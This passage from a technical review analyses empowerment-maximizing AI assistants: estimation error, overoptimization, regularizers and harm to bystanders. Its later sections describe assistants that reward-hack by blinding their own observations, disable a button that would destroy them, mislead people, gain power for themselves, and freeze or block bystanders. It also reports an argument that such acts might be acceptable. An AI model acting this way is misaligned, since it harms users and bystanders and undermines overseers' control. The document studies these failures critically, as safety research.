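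Even a perfect f gives a very noisy estimate when the true information I is large. For a perfect f, exp(f) is the density ratio between true and shuffled pairs, and its variance under shuffling is their chi-squared divergence. This variance is at least e^I − 1, because the order-2 Rényi divergence is at least the KL divergence, which is I. At I = 10 nats, getting a standard error of 0.1 in the second average takes at least 2.2 million shuffled pairs. Smaller samples usually miss the rare, very large ratios, which makes the second average too low and the estimate too high.

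*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) shows that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information that holds for any distribution needs a sample exponential in the size of the bound. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a version for KL divergence, in which such a bound computed from n samples almost never exceeds log n. This limit hardly matters for a single choice among six actions, but to certify the full 17.9 nats for ten such choices, an assistant would need about 6^10, or 60 million, samples.

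| Quantity | Upper limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True empowerment over T steps | T × log(number of actions) | 17.9 nats (ten steps, six actions) |
| AvE, counted states | log(number of rollouts) | 6.9 nats (1,000 rollouts) |
| AvE, variance | None, unless the space is bounded | – |
| InfoNCE objective | log(number of candidates) | 5.5 nats (256 candidates) |
| ESR and EELMA score differences | None built in | – |
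| Empower's token estimate | None, but only the threshold matters | – |
| Donsker–Varadhan estimate | None | – |

A developer can add the missing ceiling by clipping the estimates. True effective empowerment for one action out of six lies between 0 and 1.8 nats, so clipping to that range can only reduce the error of any estimate outside it. The developer should average ESR's reward over many future states before clipping, because a single sample can fall outside the range even when there is no error. After clipping, the total over all future steps is at most 18 nats with ESR's discount factor of 0.9. Clipping helps less with text, where the ceiling is 11.8 nats per token, or nearly 1,200 nats for a 100-token message.

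### Measuring the tail

The published evaluations of these four systems report success rates, correlations and average errors, which don't show whether the estimation error has a heavy tail. As with reward models, a test of ordinary size would probably miss a huge error that occurs in one state in a million. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of reward-model scores but couldn't observe the errors directly, whereas errors in empowerment estimates can be observed directly in small environments.

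The first step is to compute true empowerment exactly. A 5-by-5 grid with a person and four identical movable boxes has 265,650 arrangements, few enough to list every transition. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly improves the action probabilities p, then gives the channel capacity for AvE. For ESR, the person's and the assistant's policies determine the exact distribution of future states. Counting sampled transitions, as Song and colleagues did, is less suitable because it overstates small values. With 5 actions, 25 possible next states and 100 visits, counting gives about 0.5 nats on average even when the actions have no influence.

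Next, researchers would train the estimator on data from the reference policy, using several random seeds, and record its error in every state. They would then weight each state by how often the reference policy visits it to calculate error quantiles, such as the error exceeded one time in 1,000 or one time in a million. Because the list of states is complete, these quantiles account for states too rare to appear in any sample.

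A Hill plot would then estimate the tail index. From a large sample of errors, take the k largest, X₁ to X_k, and the next largest, X_(k+1), and compute

estimated index = k / ( sum of log(X_i / X_(k+1)) for i from 1 to k ).

The plot shows this estimate for many values of k. For a Pareto tail, the estimate levels off near the true index. For an exponential tail, it keeps rising as k shrinks, from about 5.5 at k = 10,000 to about 10 at k = 100 in a sample of a million. The standard error is roughly the index divided by √k, so an estimate of 1.5 from 400 errors has a 95 per cent interval of about 1.35 to 1.65. If the true index were 1.35, only a Rényi penalty of order above 3.9 would limit the average error.

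The last step is to search for errors by training an assistant to maximize estimated minus true empowerment. If both are fixed for each state, the worst case can be found without this search. The average error is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so maximizing it under a KL or chi-squared constraint is a convex problem that standard software can solve. For ESR, both quantities change as the assistant learns, so researchers would have to run the search. Running it once with the networks frozen and once with retraining would show how much retraining protects against these errors.

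Repeating the measurement with larger grids, longer horizons and less training data would show whether the tail gets heavier as the problem gets harder, as the rollout model above predicts for AvE's variance. Grid experiments can't show what happens in a web browser or a long conversation.

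## Whether the guarantees hold for an empowerment-maximizing assistant

Suppose a company runs an assistant that manages people's files, calendars and home devices. Reviewers have read its logs and found its behaviour acceptable, so the company uses it as the reference policy. The company then trains a new version by reinforcement learning to maximize each user's estimated empowerment. It uses an estimator that works like ESR and clips the estimates to the range that true empowerment can take.

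The true reward is welfare, meaning what is actually good for the people affected. With welfare on the same scale as empowerment, the proxy error has two parts:

estimated empowerment − welfare = (estimated − true empowerment) + (true empowerment − welfare).

The first bracket is the estimation error and the second is the welfare gap. Clipping bounds the estimation error, at 1.8 nats for a choice among six actions, but does not affect the welfare gap. Empowerment can't fall below zero, but a person's welfare has no such lower bound. If rare losses of welfare are as heavy-tailed as the errors in case (c), a KL or chi-squared budget does not bound the average welfare gap, however good the estimator is.

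The middle column of this table comes from published theorems about rewards in general, so the right-hand column is an inference from the theorems' assumptions, not a published finding.

| Guarantee | What the theorem assumes | Does this assistant meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| χPO and similar methods | Comparisons that follow the true reward | No, there are no comparisons |
| Correlated-proxy bound | A fixed proxy with a known correlation to the true reward | Only while the estimate is frozen |
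| Rényi or chi-squared limit on average error | A fixed error with enough finite moments | Yes for a frozen, clipped estimate's error; unknown for the welfare gap |
| Ratio cap | A fixed cost with a finite mean | Yes, if the cap covers whole interactions |
| Uncertainty penalty | A low estimate of the true reward that is correct everywhere | No, because it misses shared errors and the welfare gap |

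### Preference proofs without preferences

χPO's theorem starts from comparisons that follow the true reward, and an empowerment objective has none. ESR learns from records of what people and assistants did. Ellis and colleagues trained Empower on finished programs partly because human labels are expensive and slow to collect.

A developer could create comparisons by using the estimator to pick the more empowering of two answers. The theorem would then apply with estimated empowerment in place of the true reward, so it would guarantee a good score on the estimate but would not bound either part of the proxy error.

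A larger change is to ask users directly. The reference assistant writes two answers, and the user marks the one that makes them feel more empowered. This is ordinary preference training, except that the question is about empowerment. If the choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the theorem's other assumptions hold, χPO's policy will do nearly as well on felt empowerment as any policy that the data cover well. The company no longer needs an empowerment estimator, but it now has to collect labels.

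People may also feel empowered without gaining any influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, warns that systems optimized for short-term satisfaction may learn behaviour that undermines users' long-term empowerment. People might feel more empowered when an assistant confidently makes a decision for them than when it explains how to make it. χPO's guarantee doesn't cover this kind of consistent mistake.

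Users could judge better after living with the results, for example by comparing a month with one assistant to a month with another. But each comparison would then span many conversations, which makes coverage worse. A good policy with a coverage coefficient of 1.1 for one conversation has a coefficient of 1.1^30, or about 17, for 30 independent conversations. The guarantee would then require about 16 times as many comparisons, each of which takes two months to collect.

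### A reward that changes with the policy

The correlated-proxy bound doesn't need comparisons, but Laidlaw and colleagues define the correlation for a fixed reward function, and estimated empowerment is not fixed.

Effective empowerment (Myers et al., *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*) depends on the assistant's behavior, so the reward for a given state can change when that behavior changes. For example, if the assistant operates the two-button device described earlier and stops reversing instructions, the user's empowerment rises from 0.37 to 0.69 nats. Heitzig and Potham (2026) acknowledge in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that their measure of human power has the same property. They call this performative reinforcement learning, in which a policy alters the reward it is trained on.

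A short derivation, which is not in any of these papers, shows what happens to the bound. Write R′(π) for the estimate when the assistant follows π. The gain that training reports is

J(π, R′(π)) − J(π₀, R′(π₀)) = [ J(π, R′(π₀)) − J(π₀, R′(π₀)) ] + J(π, R′(π) − R′(π₀)).

The theorem covers only the part in square brackets, where the estimate stays as it was at the start. The last term is the change in the estimate itself. In the earlier example, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guaranteed a true gain of at least 0.375. If 0.4 of that 0.9 comes from the change in the estimate, the theorem applies only to the remaining 0.5, and the guaranteed minimum falls to −0.125.

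The shift could be harmless, as when the assistant learns to follow instructions correctly, but it could also be harmful. Under the reference policy, a user's instructions have lasting effects and their small talk has none, so empowerment is high when the user is getting something done. Suppose the new assistant learns to rearrange the user's files in a different way after every casual remark. The remarks now have lasting and distinct effects, so the user's true empowerment during small talk rises to its maximum. A retrained estimator would measure this correctly, and its estimate would be equally high in every situation. The reward would then have no correlation with welfare, because it would never vary.

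A divergence penalty would still discourage this behaviour, because the reference assistant almost never rearranges files without being asked. However, the penalty would no longer come with a proven minimum gain.

The theorem applies again if the company trains the estimator once on the reference assistant's logs, measures its correlation with welfare and never updates it. However, the estimate would then describe how much influence users would have if the reference assistant took over at the next step, so it would not reward better help later on. The company would also lose ESR's ability to correct an overestimate once the assistant starts to exploit it.

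A compromise is to train in stages. At the end of each stage, the current assistant becomes the reference policy, the company retrains and freezes the estimator, and people judge a fresh sample of interactions to remeasure the correlation. Each stage then has its own guarantee relative to the one before, but requires a new set of human judgments.

The theorem depends on the correlation between a user's empowerment and welfare across the situations that the reference assistant encounters. Existing evidence concerns the agent's own influence instead. Ellis and colleagues cite a finding by Song and colleagues that effective empowerment is highly correlated with how well language-model agents do their tasks.

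### Ratio caps and changes in the user

A ratio cap limits expected cost without mentioning the proxy, so it doesn't matter that the proxy shifts. What has to stay fixed is the cost. The probability of a whole interaction is a product of three factors:

(assistant's choices) × (user's choices) × (responses of everything else).

If the user and the rest of the world respond to events in the same way as they did in the logs, their factors cancel in the density ratio. Capping the assistant's part of the ratio at 10 then keeps the expected loss from the interaction within 10 times its logged value. This bound covers both the welfare gap and the estimation error, provided that the logged loss has a finite mean.

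The cancellation fails if users change their behaviour for reasons outside the interaction. Suppose users in the logs checked 90 per cent of the assistant's payments, but stop checking after reading that the new version is more reliable. Unchecked payments then become 10 times as common, even if the assistant's behaviour stays the same. If the cap also lets that behaviour change by a factor of 10, the expected cost of unchecked mistakes could rise 100-fold.

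The cap on the density ratio also has to cover the whole interaction, not just single answers, because the harm a message does can depend on what the assistant does next. When the reference assistant writes "I'll renew your insurance", the message is harmless because a renewal follows. The new assistant might send the message just as often, so that its density ratio is 1, and then not renew the insurance.

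### What several estimators can and can't catch

An uncertainty penalty catches only errors the estimators don't share, so combining different methods should help more than retraining one method with new random seeds. For example, AvE's variance measure rewards moving people to windy places, but a well-trained ESR does not. If the two scores are on a common scale, using the lower one removes that incentive.

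Other estimation errors affect all estimators that use the same observations. For example, Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict the information in its own observations might do so to hack its reward. An assistant that stopped observing the rooms where a user has little control could raise the estimate of the user's empowerment without helping anyone.

No set of empowerment estimators can detect the gap between empowerment and welfare. If they all measure true empowerment exactly, their estimates are identical and the penalty on disagreement is zero.

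### When more influence is not better

The welfare gap exists because people sometimes want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have far fewer holiday options, but an assistant shouldn't obstruct the decision for that reason.

The theorem linking effective empowerment to reward concerns an average over possible goals, so it doesn't rule out such conflicts. Suppose a person could have any of ten goals and can reach each with probability 0.5. An assistant that raises nine of these probabilities to 0.6 and lowers the tenth to zero improves the average from 0.5 to 0.54. If the person has the tenth goal, the assistant has made things much worse.

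An invented example shows how an exact, bounded estimate can still lead to overoptimization. The assistant answers each request with a menu of options, each of which reliably leads to a different result. A menu of k options therefore gives the user log k nats of empowerment, which the estimate matches exactly. Reading each option reduces the user's welfare by 0.05 units, so welfare is log k − 0.05k.

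| Options on the menu | Share under the reference policy | Empowerment (nats) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.9% | 1.39 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 10% | 2.77 | 1.97 |
| 256 | 0.1% | 5.55 | −7.25 |

Under the reference policy, empowerment has a correlation of 0.41 with welfare, so it counts as a correlated proxy. The best policy would always offer 16 options, but the policy with the most empowerment always offers 256.

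The next table shows the changes relative to the reference policy when the assistant gains as much empowerment as each limit allows.

| Limit | Share of 256-option menus | Change in empowerment | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or an uncertainty penalty | 100% | +4.02 | −8.51 |
| KL budget of 0.1 | 1.6% | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Chi-squared budget of 0.1 | 0.4% | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| Rényi budget of 0.1, order 4 | 0.2% | +0.09 | +0.04 |
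| Ratio cap of 10 | 1% | +1.27 | +0.62 |
| Ratio cap of 100 | 10% | +1.52 | −0.21 |
| Ban menus rarer than 1% | 0 | +1.24 | +0.72 |
| Ban menus rarer than 0.01% | 100% | +4.02 | −8.51 |

No KL budget raises welfare by more than 0.016, while a chi-squared budget of about 9 raises it by 0.45. The KL row alone would not show that KL is worse, because KL and chi-squared budgets of the same size are not equally strict. Under a KL penalty, doubling the odds of a 16-option menu against a 4-option one multiplies the odds of a 256-option menu against the 4-option one by eight. Under a chi-squared penalty, the density ratio rises only linearly with empowerment, so the useful 16-option menu can become common while the harmful 256-option menu stays fairly rare.

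The correlated-proxy bound works here because the estimate is fixed. With a chi-squared budget of 0.1, the bound guarantees a welfare gain of at least 0.024, and the actual gain is 0.046. However, a sample of 500 interactions has a 61 per cent chance of containing no 256-option menu, in which case the recommended penalty would be zero.

The ratio cap of 10 does well partly by luck, because the reference assistant offers the best menu 10 per cent of the time. The ban depends even more on its threshold. Any threshold between 0.1 and 10 per cent gives the best possible result, but one below 0.1 per cent has no effect.

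### Soft maximization of human power

Some proponents of empowerment have responded to these problems by changing both the measure and how hard the assistant optimizes it. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an assistant that favours actions that score higher on human power but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one. They list this soft maximization as a way to avoid the risks of over-optimization. In their 2026 paper, they explain that some actions will seem empowering only because the assistant's model is wrong or the measure omits an important aspect of power.

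In the 2026 version, the assistant chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term human power, in bits, that the action leads to, and β sets how strongly the assistant optimizes. A KL penalty would produce the same policy if the reference policy chose every action equally often, but such a reference is not a trusted one. With ordinary empowerment as Q and β = 1, the assistant in the menu example would offer 256 options 93 per cent of the time. Even with β = 0, it would do so a third of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for the logged assistant. Soft optimization alone therefore gives little protection here, and it would be safer to combine it with a trusted reference policy.

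Heitzig and Potham's new measure starts with the probability that a person would attain each goal they might have, given a model of how that person behaves. It raises each probability to a power (they prefer 2), adds the results and takes the logarithm to base 2. As with ordinary empowerment, someone who can reliably choose among k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power, but a person who often picks the wrong option has less.

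In the menu example, suppose users are 17 times as likely to pick the option they want as each other option. They get what they want 85 per cent of the time with 4 options, 53 per cent with 16 and 6 per cent with 256. The new measure gives these menus 1.53, 2.17 and 0 bits, so it correctly ranks the 16-option menu highest. With β = 5, the assistant would offer 256 options only 0.05 per cent of the time.

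This result depends on the assistant's model of the user. If the assistant wrongly models users as 300 times as likely to pick the right option, the 256-option menu gets the highest score and the assistant offers it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The welfare gap then comes from an error in the behaviour model. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour.

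Heitzig and Potham's measure is also averse to risk. Suppose a person has five reliable options, and the assistant can add a sixth at some risk of leaving them permanently with no choice. An assistant that maximizes average empowerment would accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. In the simplest version of Heitzig and Potham's formula, the limit is 4 per cent, and it falls to 0.02 per cent when the parameter for aversion to low power over time rises from 1 to 5. The theory doesn't set this parameter, so the designers have to choose it.

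Another option in the 2026 paper is to weight goals by how likely the person is to have them. This would help the person whose one real goal became unreachable, but it requires the goal inference that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

### Gains for one person at another's expense

Everything so far concerns a single user. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) placed a bystander in the same grid as the user and trained assistants on four objectives, including sampled empowerment and AvE's variance measure. In one grid, the user started boxed into a corner and the bystander stood in a hallway. The assistant freed the user by pushing a box that then blocked the hallway, although it could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so increasingly often.

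The two people were not competing, since both could reach the goal and occupy it together. When the researchers varied the positions of the goal and a key in the hallway grid, the empowerment-maximizing assistant still reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of 110 layouts. This shows that the effect can happen without any large estimation error, because the objective leaves out the bystander. The layouts can't be used to estimate how often it would happen elsewhere, since the researchers designed the grids by hand and say the effect requires a bottleneck.

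Maximizing the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment mostly solved the bystander's problem. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly, and Yang and colleagues question whether that still counts as effective assistance. They also doubt that the method would scale to many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do.

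A sum also permits large sacrifices. If the user goes from 2 bits of power to 5 and the bystander from 2 bits to none, the total rises from 4 to 5. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's power as

−log₂( sum over people of 2^(−ξ × power) ),

where a larger ξ protects the least powerful more. With ξ = 1, the same change lowers the combined figure from 1 to about −0.04. They prove that no gain to one other person who also has 1 bit can make up for taking someone's last bit, and with ξ = 3 the same is true of gains to seven such people.

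Heitzig and Potham accept that their assistant might still do things that many people would object to. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently end its help, though it would often leave a pause button working. It might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if that helped them coordinate. It might also gain more power for itself than it gives to humans. Heitzig and Potham reply that the assistant would do these things only when doing so increases total human power, so it is unclear whether these behaviors are undesirable. That reply assumes that their measure of power captures everything that matters, which a welfare gap puts in doubt. They propose a penalty to discourage the assistant from misleading people about each other, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach.

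The regularizers can limit such behaviour whether or not the measure is right, as long as the reference assistant rarely engages in it. If the reference assistant misleads users about each other in one interaction in 10,000, capping the probability ratio at 10 for whole interactions keeps the trained assistant's rate at or below one in 1,000. To protect bystanders in the same way, reviewers would have to check the reference assistant's logs for harm to people other than the user before accepting it as a reference.
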